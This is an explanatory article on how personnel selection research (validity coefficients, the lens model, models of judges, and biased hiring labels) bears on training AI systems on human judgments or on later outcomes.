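# Training AI on past human judgments or on outcomes: lessons from personnel selection research

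## Two kinds of training label, and how selection researchers test a prediction

Personnel selection means choosing people for jobs. Psychologists have studied it for most of a century, mainly to find out how well interviews, tests and application forms predict who will do a job well. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the American professional body for the branch of psychology concerned with people at work, publishes guidelines for checking whether a selection method works. The American Psychological Association has formally approved the fifth edition, *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018).

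Many employers now use computer models to sort applicants. Building such a model requires past examples, each pairing what the employer knew about an applicant with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. The employer can take the label from somebody's decision about the applicant or from something that happened later, and the two models may rank the same people quite differently. Developers of AI systems face the same choice when they decide whether to reward a system for responses that human raters approve of or for results that later prove correct or useful. Selection researchers had studied what can go wrong with measures of success for decades before anyone trained a language model, so their findings may help these developers.

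### One employer, five labels

Suppose a firm has 10,000 past applications for analyst jobs and wants a model to rank the next batch. Recruiters read the résumés and chose whom to interview, and a team of interviewers then voted on offers. Those who accepted started work, and their supervisors rated them a year later. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes a similar process at a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and about nine in ten interviews ended without a hire. At those rates, the example firm interviewed 500 people and hired 50.

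The firm could take any of five labels from its files. A *judgment label* records a person's decision or rating. An *outcome label* records what happened afterwards. Some of the five don't fit clearly into either type.

| Label | What it records | Past cases | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview decision | Whether a recruiter chose to interview the applicant | 10,000 | Judgment |
| Hired, with blanks as failures | Whether the firm hired the applicant, with "no" for everyone it never interviewed | 10,000 | Mixed, but mostly the recruiter's judgment |
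| Hired if interviewed | Whether the firm hired the applicant, for interviewed people only | 500 | Mixed |
| Supervisor rating | How a supervisor scored the employee's work | 50 | Judgment, made after seeing the work |
| Work record | Sales, or length of stay | 50 | Outcome |

The interview decision is the simplest case. A model trained on it predicts whom the firm's recruiters would have picked, not whether those people could do the job.

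Coding every applicant as hired or not hired mostly reproduces the recruiter's decisions, though it can look like a step toward training on results. Of the 9,950 people coded as not hired, the firm never interviewed 9,500, so their label records only that a recruiter rejected them. An applicant who would have been the best analyst of her year enters the training data as a failure if a recruiter skipped her résumé. This coding is easy to adopt by accident, since a personnel database may well have a "hired" column that reads "no" for everyone who wasn't hired.

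Dropping the 9,500 leaves the label "hired if interviewed". Whether it counts as an outcome or a judgment depends on what the employer wants to know. For checking recruiters it is an outcome, because it records something that happened after their choice and that they did not control. In the company that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters never met the applicants. Employees the candidate would probably work under conducted the final interviews, and the hiring team graded each candidate on a rubric before it voted. The candidate also had to accept the offer. But if the employer wants to know who would do the job well, the same label is mostly another group's judgment. Li and colleagues, who compared a model trained on this label with a model of the recruiters' own choices, are open about that. They define a high-quality applicant as one who meets the firm's hiring criteria "(whatever that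 may be)" and accepts the offer.

A supervisor rates an employee after months of work, and so has seen far more than any recruiter or interviewer. The rating is still an opinion, and two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. Ratings are appealing partly because they are convenient. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), a paper on biased data in machine learning, uses the example of a company that wants to predict how good an employee an applicant would be. The company has no direct record of how good its employees are, but it has their performance reviews on file, so its engineers train the model on those.

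That leaves the work record, which needs no rater. It shows facts such as whether money came in and when an employee left. Judgment can still affect it, because a manager may have decided to dismiss the employee. How far it counts as an outcome label is therefore a matter of degree.

The number of usable cases falls from 10,000 at the top of the table to 50 at the bottom. The firm has the fewest labels of the kind closest to the work, and it has them only for people whom both recruiters and interviewers liked. Real employers may have fewer still. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotions for only a small subset of the company's hires. A firm that trains on interview decisions may know that other labels would be better but have too few of them.

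### Predictors, criteria and the validity coefficient

Selection psychologists call the two halves of a training example the *predictor* and the *criterion*. The predictor is information available before the decision and used to forecast success, such as a test score or a résumé feature. The criterion is the measure of success that researchers use to check the forecast. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from 2018, defines a criterion as a standard and lists absenteeism, turnover and job performance among the most common examples.

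In machine learning, engineers often train a model on the same kind of label they later use as the criterion for testing it. This can hide a bad label. Suppose the firm trains its model on 8,000 interview decisions and tests it on the other 2,000. If the model agrees with the recruiters 97% of the time, compared with 95% for a model that rejects everyone, the firm has learned that its model copies recruiters well. Neither this test nor any further test against interview decisions can show whether the recruiters were right.

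So researchers have to justify the criterion before any correlation with it means much. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how the US armed forces measure job performance, puts this before every statistical question. It cites the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who in 1949 used the term "ultimate criterion" for an employer's complete goal in selecting or training people for a given kind of work. Nobody can observe that goal directly, so whatever an employer measures is an approximation, and the value of a study of a predictor depends on how close the approximation is. For years the armed forces had checked their aptitude test mostly against grades in military training, which were available and reasonably reliable. But the grades came largely from written tests, and the services eventually set up a project to measure performance on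 the job.

Once researchers have a criterion, they can run the test in two ways. In a predictive study, they usually give the test to applicants, wait, and collect the criterion later. In a concurrent study, they give it to current employees, whose performance they can measure right away. The predictive design is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it takes longer. In a 2023 article on the value of common selection methods, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put the share of concurrent studies at about 80%.

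Either way the usual summary is the *validity coefficient*, the correlation between predictor and criterion. OPM's *Designing an Assessment Strategy*, guidance from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, describes it as the most common measure of predictive validity. For predictor scores $X$ and criterion scores $Y$,

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X, Y)}{s_X \, s_Y},$$

where the covariance on top measures how far the two scores rise and fall together, and the standard deviations below (each a measure of spread) put the result on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0 the predictor gives no help, at least if the relationship is a straight line. At 1 it orders people perfectly.

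What would a correlation of .30 do for the firm? Say it has two applicants, picked at random, and gives the job to the one with the higher predictor score. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the chance that this person also turns out better on the criterion is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi},$$

a formula that Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, takes from a 1994 paper by the psychologist Dunlap. For $r = .30$ it comes to about 60%. In a hundred such choices the firm gets 60 right where a coin would get 50. Raising the correlation to .50 brings the figure only to 67.

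That is a weak result for any single pair, but the predictor helps more when the firm can be selective. If the firm takes the top-scoring 5% of a large pool, then under the same bell-curve assumption the average person it takes will perform about 0.6 standard deviations above the average applicant, or better than roughly 73 applicants in 100. A perfect predictor would give about 2.1 standard deviations. The National Research Council's study makes a similar point with an invented table of 400 people and a correlation of .40. Of the 100 people with low test scores, 47 performed unacceptably, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. Yet only 15 of the high scorers were superior performers, and so were 2 of the low scorers.

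A validity of .30 is common for a respectable selection method. Sackett and colleagues give an average of .42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and the same scoring, and .38 for questionnaires about a person's past that are scored using data on earlier employees. For tests of cognitive ability, they report .31 from older studies and .23 from studies done in this century. They corrected these estimates upward for random error in the criterion and, where they thought it justified, for the narrower spread of scores among people an employer has already selected. Before correction, the .23 was .16. Validity also varies a lot between settings. For structured interviews, it ranges from .18 to .66 across the middle 80% of settings, so the validity for a particular employer may be far from .42.

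### Random and systematic error in a label

All five of the firm's labels contain errors, and for training a model the pattern of the errors matters at least as much as their size. One way to write a label is

$$L = T + b(x) + e.$$

Here $T$ is the applicant's true standing on whatever the firm cares about, and $x$ is the set of applicant features the model receives as input. $b(x)$ is *systematic error*, which varies with those features, and $e$ is *random error*, which averages zero among applicants who share the same features.

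Suppose a recruiter scores résumés out of ten. She works fast (Li and colleagues cite a study of software hiring in which the median recruiter spent 31 seconds on a résumé), and her scores vary randomly by about 2 points. She also takes half a point off anyone from a university she hasn't heard of. If we average her scores over 400 such applicants, the random error shrinks to about a tenth of a point, since it falls with the square root of the number of cases, but the half-point penalty remains. More data from the same recruiter would only make the penalty easier for a model to detect and learn.

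A label can contain both random and systematic error. *The Fragility of Fairness*, citing earlier research, says that performance reviews are often a weaker signal of true performance for some demographic groups and are also too low for those groups. The weaker signal is extra random error. The low scores are a systematic error, which collecting more reviews won't correct.

Whether an error counts as random can depend on how the firm runs its process. Some recruiters are stricter than others. In the company that Li and colleagues studied, chance determined which recruiter read each application, so any applicant could get a strict one. For a model trained without data on who read each application, that strictness would be noise. If the company had instead sent every application from one campus to its strictest recruiter, the same strictness would have systematically penalized applicants from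 that campus.

AI graders, meaning AI models that score or rank the work of people or other models, also make both sorts of error. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models as résumé screeners, had four models compare pairs of résumés. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Repeating the question in the same order does not remove this bias, but showing each pair in both orders and averaging the answers should remove much of it. The audit also found that the same numerical score meant different things from different models. This does not affect a ranking if one model scores every applicant, but it would distort the ranking if a firm split its applicants among several models.

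### The same choice in training AI systems

Developers of language models often start from *preference labels*. A rater reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. This is a judgment label, much like the interview decision. The developers fit a *reward model* to many preference labels so that it gives higher scores to the kind of response raters preferred. They then use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to train the language model to produce responses that score well. During this training, the reward model scores many responses in place of the raters, who will never read them.

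For some tasks, developers don't need a human rater. A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its software tests or whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. A reward can also depend on a later event, such as whether a customer had to write in again after the system handled their complaint. Both kinds of reward are closer to the work record, though somebody still had to choose the test or the event.

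In both fields, judgments are usually easier to collect in large numbers, and the results people care about most tend to come late and for fewer cases. An employer or developer choosing between them needs to know when a model that copies judges also reproduces their errors, and what it would take to train on results instead.

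## What a model learns when it is fitted to a judge's decisions

Suppose the firm fits a statistical model to the scores that one recruiter has given to résumés. Perhaps surprisingly, most studies find that such a model is slightly better than the person it copies. Psychologists noticed this in the 1960s, with judges such as clinical psychologists, and called the method *bootstrapping*. (Statisticians use the same word for an unrelated way of resampling data.) A plainer name is a *model of the judge*, because researchers fit the model to a person's judgments and then use it in that person's place.

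The usual explanation is that people don't follow their own rules very consistently. A recruiter may count experience about twice as heavily as grades, but her scores also shift for other reasons. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) lists fatigue, headaches, boredom and the strength of the most recent applications among such influences. Their effects are mostly random error, which averages out over many résumés, so a model fitted to her scores recovers her rule, even if it is a bad one, without the inconsistency.

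### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as someone who sees an outcome only through a lens made of the available clues. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker put the picture into the form that researchers still use, an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her judgments and the criterion.
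- $R_e$ is the predictability of the criterion: how well the best linear combination of the recorded features (a weighted sum of them) correlates with it.
- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency: how well the best linear combination of the same features correlates with her own scores. It equals 1 if she applies one fixed set of weights every time.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two linear models. It equals 1 if her weights are right, up to a change of scale.
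- $C$ is the correlation between what the two linear models leave unexplained. It is positive if she responds to something useful that the weighted features miss.

The equation follows from splitting two scores. Put the judge's scores $J$ and the criterion $Y$ on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and write each as a linear prediction from the features plus a remainder: $J = \hat{J} + u$ and $Y = \hat{Y} + v$. Least-squares fitting guarantees that neither remainder correlates with any feature, so the cross terms vanish and

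$$\operatorname{cov}(J, Y) = \operatorname{cov}(\hat{J}, \hat{Y}) + \operatorname{cov}(u, v).$$

The predictions $\hat{J}$ and $\hat{Y}$ have standard deviations of $R_s$ and $R_e$, and the remainders have standard deviations of $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviations of its two variables gives the equation.

Now let the firm use $\hat{J}$, the model of the judge, in place of the judge. Its correlation with the criterion is

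$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\hat{J}, \hat{Y})}{R_s} = \frac{G\,R_e\,R_s}{R_s} = G\,R_e.$$

Her inconsistency and whatever she knew beyond the features have cancelled out, but her weights still affect the model's validity through $G$. A linear model trained on unlimited outcomes would be $\hat{Y}$ itself, with a validity of $R_e$. The difference between $R_e$ and $G R_e$ is the validity lost by copying someone with imperfect weights, and collecting more of her judgments won't reduce it.

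The table gives the validities for a hypothetical recruiter with $R_e = .60$, $R_s = .70$ and $G = .80$, first if she knows nothing beyond the recorded features and then if she knows a fair amount more.

| Who or what ranks the applicants | $C = 0$ | $C = .30$ |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter | .34 | .51 |
| The model of the recruiter | .48 | .48 |
| A model trained on unlimited outcomes | .60 | .60 |

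Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a method with a validity of .34 picks the better of two random applicants about 61% of the time. The figure is about 66% for a validity of .48 and about 70% for .60.

A $G$ of .80 is easier to reach than it may sound. In an example from Dawes, the correct formula gives two of four uncorrelated predictors twice the weight of the other two, and the judge reverses those weights. The two formulas still correlate .80. If the predictors are positively correlated, as test scores and grades usually are, the correlation between the formulas is even higher.

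In the right-hand column, the recruiter predicts better than the model of herself. Perhaps she recognizes that a project on a résumé was unusually hard, while the firm's data include only a job title and a number of years. With these numbers, she outperforms her model once $C$ exceeds about .25. The threshold is lower where outcomes are less predictable. Sackett and colleagues averaged over every combination of five common selection methods and got a validity of .47. Replacing .60 with .47 lowers the threshold to about .18, because there is less to gain from applying the features consistently and more variance is left for private knowledge to explain. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) link that leftover share, $1 - R_e^2$, to what the book *Noise* calls "objective ignorance". At a predictability of .47, it is 78% of the variance in the outcome.

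The models need not be linear. If we replace each linear prediction with the best possible prediction from the same features, linear or not, the remainders still don't correlate with the features, and the equation holds with new values. $C$ then comes only from information outside the data. Current machine learning is closer to this case, because a flexible model can also pick up a recruiter's thresholds and exceptions. A model that fits her decisions more closely copies more of her rules, both good and bad. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that linear models can misdescribe an evaluator's rule very badly. They propose a method that assumes only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. On Tripadvisor hotel reviews, the method removed up to 69% of the error caused by linear regression's poor fit, though the improvement was modest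 compared with the noise in the ratings.

### How much better the models do

Lewis Goldberg ran the classic test in 1970. Twenty-nine judges, all clinical psychologists or advanced students of the subject, read patients' scores on the eleven scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Their ratings were compared with a later diagnosis based on fuller information. According to Dawes, the judges' ratings correlated .28 with the diagnosis on average, and the predictions of models fitted to those ratings correlated .31. Of the 29 models, 26 did better than the judge they were fitted to. But a regression trained on the diagnoses, and tested on other patients, reached .46. Replacing the judges with models of themselves therefore raised the correlation by .03, and training on the diagnoses would have raised it by another .15.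 Dividing .31 by .46 gives a rough $G$ of .67, so the judges lost much more accuracy through poor weights than through inconsistency.

Dawes had believed that such a model works by extracting the valid principles behind an expert's judgments. In 1972 he reported a test that made him doubt this. For each task, his research assistant built 10,000 models with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that, for example, higher test scores always counted in a student's favor. Dawes also tried giving every predictor the same weight. The table shows the average validities.

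| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
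| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

Equal weights beat the weights derived from the judges in all five rows, and random weights beat them in three. The models of the judges seem to have owed much of their success to consistency and correct signs, which any sensible formula would also have. People still had to choose the features and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes was reluctant to give up entirely on the idea that a model distills an expert's knowledge, but his results leave little of the models' success for that idea to explain.

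His better-known 1979 article discusses what he called improper linear models, whose weights are not fitted to the outcome. These include models of judges and models with random or equal weights. By then he could cite only one exception to the rule that a model of a judge does at least as well as the judge.

In later reviews, the typical gain in correlation was between a few hundredths and a tenth. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper published in *Psychological Bulletin* the following year, covers 78 papers with 259 tasks and nearly 320,000 judgments. The judges' average accuracy was .55. The average $G R_e$ was .64, with $G$ at .81, $R_s$ at .80 and $C$ at only .05. However, the .64 was calculated from the formula, not by testing the models on new cases. About four in five of the tasks were laboratory experiments, and the outcomes were far more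 predictable than job performance, with an average $R_e$ of .79.

The model has almost no advantage over experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data. $C$ averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices, although the two groups faced different tasks. Putting the experts' averages into the lens model equation gives an accuracy of about .48 for the expert and .50 for the model.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found a similar result in a narrower set of studies. They included only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded experiments that gave the judges feedback. This left 35 studies, 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. On average the models' validity was .07 higher than the judges', and it was higher on 42 of the tasks. The gain was .12 for novices. For experts it was .03, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .10, so these data can't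 establish that a model of an expert is more valid than the expert. When they corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error, the overall gain rose to .23.

Only one of the 35 studies closely resembles the firm's problem. In that study, 16 managers of insurance agencies read profiles of life insurance salesmen and predicted who would succeed over a year. The models did worse than the managers by .08. One small study is weak evidence, but we would expect this sort of result if experienced managers saw something in the profiles that a weighted sum missed.

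A model of the judge is most appealing when there are no outcomes to train on. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated that situation with 1,440 Americans, who estimated the average high temperature in each month for one city in the United States, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere and one in the Southern. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve estimates for a city and used the curve's values in place of the estimates. For people working unaided, this cut the average error by 0.75°F, from about 16°F. The benefit was largest for the Southern Hemisphere cities, and there was no clear benefit for the American ones.

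Half the participants could first look at the temperature curve of an American city of their choice, which the researchers had fitted to real records. Their average error before any smoothing was 12.7°F, compared with 16.1°F for the others. Access to one real curve, even from a different city, helped more than smoothing the judgments did. Smoothing also can't correct a mistaken belief. If someone thinks July is hot in Sydney, a model of her estimates will give a smooth curve that peaks in July.

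### Experts and formulas in hiring

Most research on hiring makes a slightly different comparison, between experts who weigh an applicant's scores in their heads and any fixed formula that combines the same scores. Psychologists call the formula *mechanical* combination and the expert's method *clinical* or *holistic*. The formula may be a regression trained on outcomes or a plain sum, and it is rarely a model of the expert.

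*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is the main review of these comparisons for work and study. It covers 17 studies with 25 samples. The expert always had at least the information the formula used, and in many cases had more. For job performance, the average validity was .44 for formulas and .28 for experts. The .44 is what formulas should reach once an employer has refined the weights on plenty of data. Using weights from one sample unchanged on new applicants would lower it to about .40.

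The formulas' advantage was less certain for other criteria. Formulas scored .42 and experts .36 in predicting promotion, but adjusting for new applicants lowered the formulas' score to .36. Formulas predicted job training results better, .31 to .16, but that comparison used only two samples totaling 188 people.

Training on outcomes probably explains only part of the formulas' advantage over the experts. In five of the nine job-performance samples, the formula gave every score the same weight, so the weights did not depend on outcomes. It still outperformed the experts in all five, by between .07 and .12. Weighted by sample size, the averages for those five samples are about .32 for the formula and .22 for the experts. A recruiter could have had most of the formulas' advantage with a spreadsheet and no performance data.

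Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated Dawes's random-weight test on real hiring assessments. Their three samples included 847 candidates for management jobs, all assessed by psychologists with doctorates. In one set of simulations, they applied the same random positive weights to every candidate. In another, they drew new weights for each candidate, so the formula was neither sensible nor consistent.

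In the Brunswik Society (2020) newsletter, the two researchers give detailed results for one company. Across 10,000 runs, random weights that stayed the same for every candidate had an average validity of .18 and were more accurate than the psychologists in 77% of runs. When the weights changed from candidate to candidate, the average validity fell to .09 and the psychologists were more accurate in every run. In the other two samples, the psychologists' accuracy was within the range that even the changing weights produced.

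The psychologists may still have contributed a great deal before anyone combined the scores. All the weights were positive, and the scores came from assessments that specialists had designed and carried out. Kuncel and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that people are good at collecting information about an applicant but poor at combining it. An employer who suspects that a recruiter has useful private knowledge could ask her to record it as a score. The score then becomes a feature in the lens model, and a formula can use it consistently.

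### When there are too few outcomes

So far we have assumed that the outcome-trained model has unlimited data, but the firm has only 50 hires. A regression on 50 people fits chance patterns in their data as well as real ones, and the chance patterns won't recur in the next batch of applicants. In one sample of just 35 people in Kuncel and colleagues' review, a regression's predictions from test scores, interview results and other measures correlated .78 with job performance. We should expect a lower correlation with new applicants.

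To estimate how much validity survives, Kuncel and colleagues used a formula that Browne published in 1975. If $\rho$ is the validity of the ideal weights, $N$ the number of people with known outcomes and $p$ the number of features, then the squared validity to expect among new people is about

$$\rho_c^2 = \frac{(N-p-3)\,\rho^4 + \rho^2}{(N-2p-2)\,\rho^2 + p}.$$

In the worked example, where $\rho = R_e = .60$ and $N = 50$, a model with 5 features keeps a validity of about .56 and one with 10 features about .51. With 20 features, validity drops to .41, which is below the .48 of the model of the recruiter. The two models are equally valid at around 12 features. This problem hardly affects the model of the recruiter, because the firm can fit it to thousands of scores. With 500 hires instead of 50, the 20-feature model would have a validity of .58.

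These figures make the outcome-trained model look better than it is, because they treat the 50 hires as typical applicants when recruiters and interviewers chose them. However, machine-learning engineers can limit the damage from a small sample by penalizing extreme weights during training. No such method can add the information that 50 cases lack, though, and a résumé can easily yield hundreds of features.

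Equal weights avoid the problem because there is nothing to estimate. Suppose the firm puts $k$ features on the same scale and adds them up. If each has validity $r$ and any two of them correlate $q$, the sum has validity

$$\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,q}}.$$

Four features that each have a validity of .30, and correlate .20 with one another, have a combined validity of .47 when weighted equally. That is almost as high as the validity of the model of the recruiter. The firm needs neither her scores nor any outcome data to combine the features this way, as long as it has chosen sensible ones and knows whether each is positively or negatively related to the outcome.

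Dawes's table fits this account fairly well. For the diagnoses, with a pool of about 1,200 patients, weights fitted to outcomes did much better than equal weights (.46 versus .34). For the grades, with 90 students and ten predictors, equal weights did slightly better (.60 versus .57). Equal weights also did better for the faculty ratings, with 111 students (.48 versus .38). Dawes attributed these reversals to having too few students per predictor. That is a good explanation for the grades, but the faculty ratings involved only three predictors, and by Browne's formula, fitting three weights to 111 students should cause only a small loss. Chance may account for some of the gap.

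The problem with equal weighting is that a weak feature counts as much as a strong one. Suppose a firm has a test with a validity of .50 and adds an unrelated measure with a validity of .10. Ideal weights would raise the combined validity slightly, to .51. Equal weights would lower it to .42, so the firm would do better to leave the second measure out. When two measures are unrelated, adding the weaker one with equal weight helps only if its validity is at least 41% of the stronger one's. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* examines this problem for the usual selection methods. A firm that uses every résumé feature it can extract, most of them nearly useless, can't rely on equal weights to separate the useful features from the rest.

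### Scored life histories

Personnel psychologists have also compared weights based on outcomes with weights set by experts. *Biodata* questionnaires ask applicants about their past, such as how long they stayed in their last job or whether they ever led a team. In *empirical keying*, researchers give the questionnaire to people whose success they can measure, then assign points to each answer according to how strongly it is associated with that success. In *rational keying*, experts assign the points by reasoning about which experiences should matter.

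The average validity of .38 given earlier for such questionnaires is for empirical keying. Sackett and colleagues put the average for rational keying at .22. The difference is clear even though validity varies across settings, with a standard deviation of .09 for empirical keying and .06 for rational keying. If the two figures came from the same questionnaires and the same people, their ratio of .58 would be something like a low value of $G$ for the experts.

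The two averages come from different questionnaires and different sets of studies, which may also differ in the jobs and the people who answered, so the comparison is only suggestive. Empirical keying requires a large workforce and good records, and employers that have both may run better selection programs in other ways too. A rational key also differs from a model of a judge, because experts state the key's weights directly, while the model's weights are inferred from the judge's actual decisions. People's stated rules can differ from what they do.

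An empirical key built at one employer can also work poorly at others. Rothstein et al. (1990) point out that researchers usually build keys on workers from a single organization, so a key can include items that work only there. They built theirs on several organizations, kept only the items that performed adequately across them, and checked the result on about 11,000 supervisors in 79 organizations. Few employers could gather such data alone.

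Finally, the criterion in such studies is often a supervisor's rating, so an empirical key trained on it identifies the life histories that go with high ratings. The key may well predict good work too, but how much of the .38 reflects good work depends on how accurately supervisors judge it.

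## When a judge's errors pass into the model

The recruiter in the last section had imperfect weights, and the model of her kept them. Such errors matter more when they fall on one group of applicants, such as women or people from little-known universities. A model trained on biased decisions often repeats the bias, but the same recruiter's files can also produce a model that treats the group worse or better than she did.

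### A biased screener who is also inconsistent

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, uses a simple model to explain how this can happen. A screener repeatedly chooses one of two applicants to interview. Applicants of type 1 would pass the interview with probability $p_1$, and applicants of type 0 with a lower probability, $p_0$. The screener earns a reward when her pick passes, but she also likes picking type 0, perhaps because those applicants went to her university. The weather, a sports result or her mood can also push her either way at random. Overall, she picks the type 1 applicant with probability $q$, which is below one half.

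An engineer then gets her records. The label is 1 for applicants who got an interview and passed it, and 0 for everyone else, much like "hired, with blanks as failures" in the first section. With enough data, the average label approaches $q\,p_1$ for type 1 and $(1-q)\,p_0$ for type 0. The algorithm picks whichever type has the higher average, and it does so every time. It therefore picks the better type only if

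$$q\,p_1 > (1-q)\,p_0, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q > \frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}.$$

If $p_1 = .6$ and $p_0 = .4$, the threshold is .40. If the screener picks type 1, the better type, 30% of the time, the average labels are .18 for type 1 and .28 for type 0, so the algorithm always picks type 0. Automation then lowers the pass rate from 46% to 40%, because the screener sometimes went against her preference and picked type 1, and the algorithm never does. If she picks the better type 45% of the time, the average labels are .27 for type 1 and .22 for type 0, so the algorithm always picks type 1 and the pass rate rises from 49% to 60%.

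The algorithm corrects the judge's bias only if she is inconsistent enough. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point to her and picking type 0 is worth .3. The better applicant's higher chance of passing is worth .2, so she picks that applicant only when a random push in the right direction exceeds .1. If the pushes follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of .19 gives a $q$ of .30, and one of about .80 gives a $q$ of .45. The algorithm starts to correct the bias at a standard deviation of about .40, four times the push she needs. That is a lot of noise, but less is enough when the two types differ more. With pass rates of .8 and .2, the algorithm corrects the bias once $q$ exceeds .20.

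Even then the correction is incomplete. At a $q$ of .45, the labels make type 1 look about 1.2 times as likely to succeed as type 0, when the true ratio is 1.5. This understatement does no harm when choosing between two otherwise identical applicants, but in a real ranking, where type is one feature among many, some strong type 1 applicants would still rank below weaker type 0 applicants. Cowgill proves that the labels give the true ratio only if the screener picks at random.

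Inconsistency works here like an accidental experiment, because it sends some applicants to interview whom the screener would normally reject. The last section treated it only as a loss, which a model of the judge removes. Differences between recruiters can also create such an experiment if chance decides who reads which application, as it did in the company that Li and colleagues studied. However, Cowgill assumes that the randomness in the screener's decisions is unrelated to an applicant's quality, and that the screener sees nothing useful beyond the recorded features, which in the lens model means a $C$ of zero.

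### The same decisions under different labels

The accidental experiment is useful only if the label includes its result. Suppose the engineer trains only on whether the screener chose to interview each person. The average label is then $q$ for type 1 and $1-q$ for type 0. If $q$ is below one half, the algorithm always picks type 0, however noisy the screener was. The table shows the percentage of picks who pass under each label, again with pass rates of .6 and .4.

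| Screener picks the better type | Screener | Model trained on interview decisions | Model trained on "interviewed and passed" | Model trained on "passed", interviewed people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 42 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 30% of the time | 46 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 45% of the time | 49 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

In the last column, the engineer drops everyone who had no interview, so the algorithm compares $p_1$ with $p_0$ directly. A little noise in the screener's decisions is enough for this comparison if the firm has plenty of data. This result favors training on "hired if interviewed", but it depends on Cowgill's assumption that the screener has no useful private knowledge.

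Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, drop that assumption and get a more surprising result. Suppose two groups of applicants have identical recorded features. Half of each group has done an impressive project, which the recruiter sees but the data don't include. Applicants with a project pass the interview 70% of the time, and those without one pass 30% of the time. The recruiter interviews everyone in the group she favors, but only those with a project in the other group.

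| | Favored group | Disfavored group |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of passing | 50% | 50% |
| Interviewed | 100% | 50% |
| Interviewed and passed | 50% | 35% |
| Passed, among those interviewed | 50% | 70% |

A model trained on either of the first two labels, "interviewed" or "interviewed and passed", ranks the disfavored group lower, but a model trained only on people who had interviews ranks it higher, because the recruiter held that group to a higher bar and interviewed only its strongest members. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. They prove that, under their assumptions, raising the bar for a group never lowers what such a model predicts for it. The 70% is still a mistake, since the two groups are equally good.

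They also tested the idea on police searches in New York, where a biased officer searches more members of a group rather than fewer. From records of more than 350,000 searches, they made data sets that imitated officers with different degrees of bias against African Americans, and trained models on each. As the bias grew, models that predicted whether an officer would search someone put more African Americans in the riskier half, as did models that assumed everyone unsearched carried nothing. Models that predicted the result of a search, trained only on people the officers had searched, put fewer African Americans in that half.

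Bias reversal requires that the recruiter judge both groups equally accurately but set a higher bar for one, and that the interview measure both fairly. Rambachan and Roth note that the conclusions could differ if she read one group's résumés less carefully or relied on a stereotype. They also include group membership in the model's inputs. Without it, the direction of the effect depends on how well the other inputs predict group membership.

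Their finding that "interviewed and passed" inherits bias is compatible with Cowgill's finding that an algorithm can correct bias using the same label, because the two results answer different questions. Rambachan and Roth show that a group's predicted score falls as the recruiter becomes more biased, while Cowgill asks whether the algorithm chooses better people than the recruiter did. At a $q$ of .45, the recruiter's bias makes the better type's score too low, but it is still the higher of the two scores.

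### Why a good fit can be a warning sign

Engineers usually judge a model by how well it fits held-out historical data. In Cowgill's example, an algorithm trained on the choices of a screener with no noise agrees with her 100% of the time. When she picks the better type 30% of the time, the algorithm always picks the other type and agrees with her 70% of the time. When she picks the better type 45% of the time, the algorithm corrects her bias by always picking that type, and agreement drops to 45%. An engineer who chose among these three algorithms by fit would reject the only one that improves on the screener's choices.

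Cowgill shows that this holds generally in his model. Wherever the algorithm corrects the bias, the screener would have had at most a 50% chance of making the same pick. A broken model also fits the screener's decisions badly, so a poor fit alone doesn't show that the algorithm has corrected the bias. To check, the firm has to find out how applicants perform when the algorithm and the screener disagree about them.

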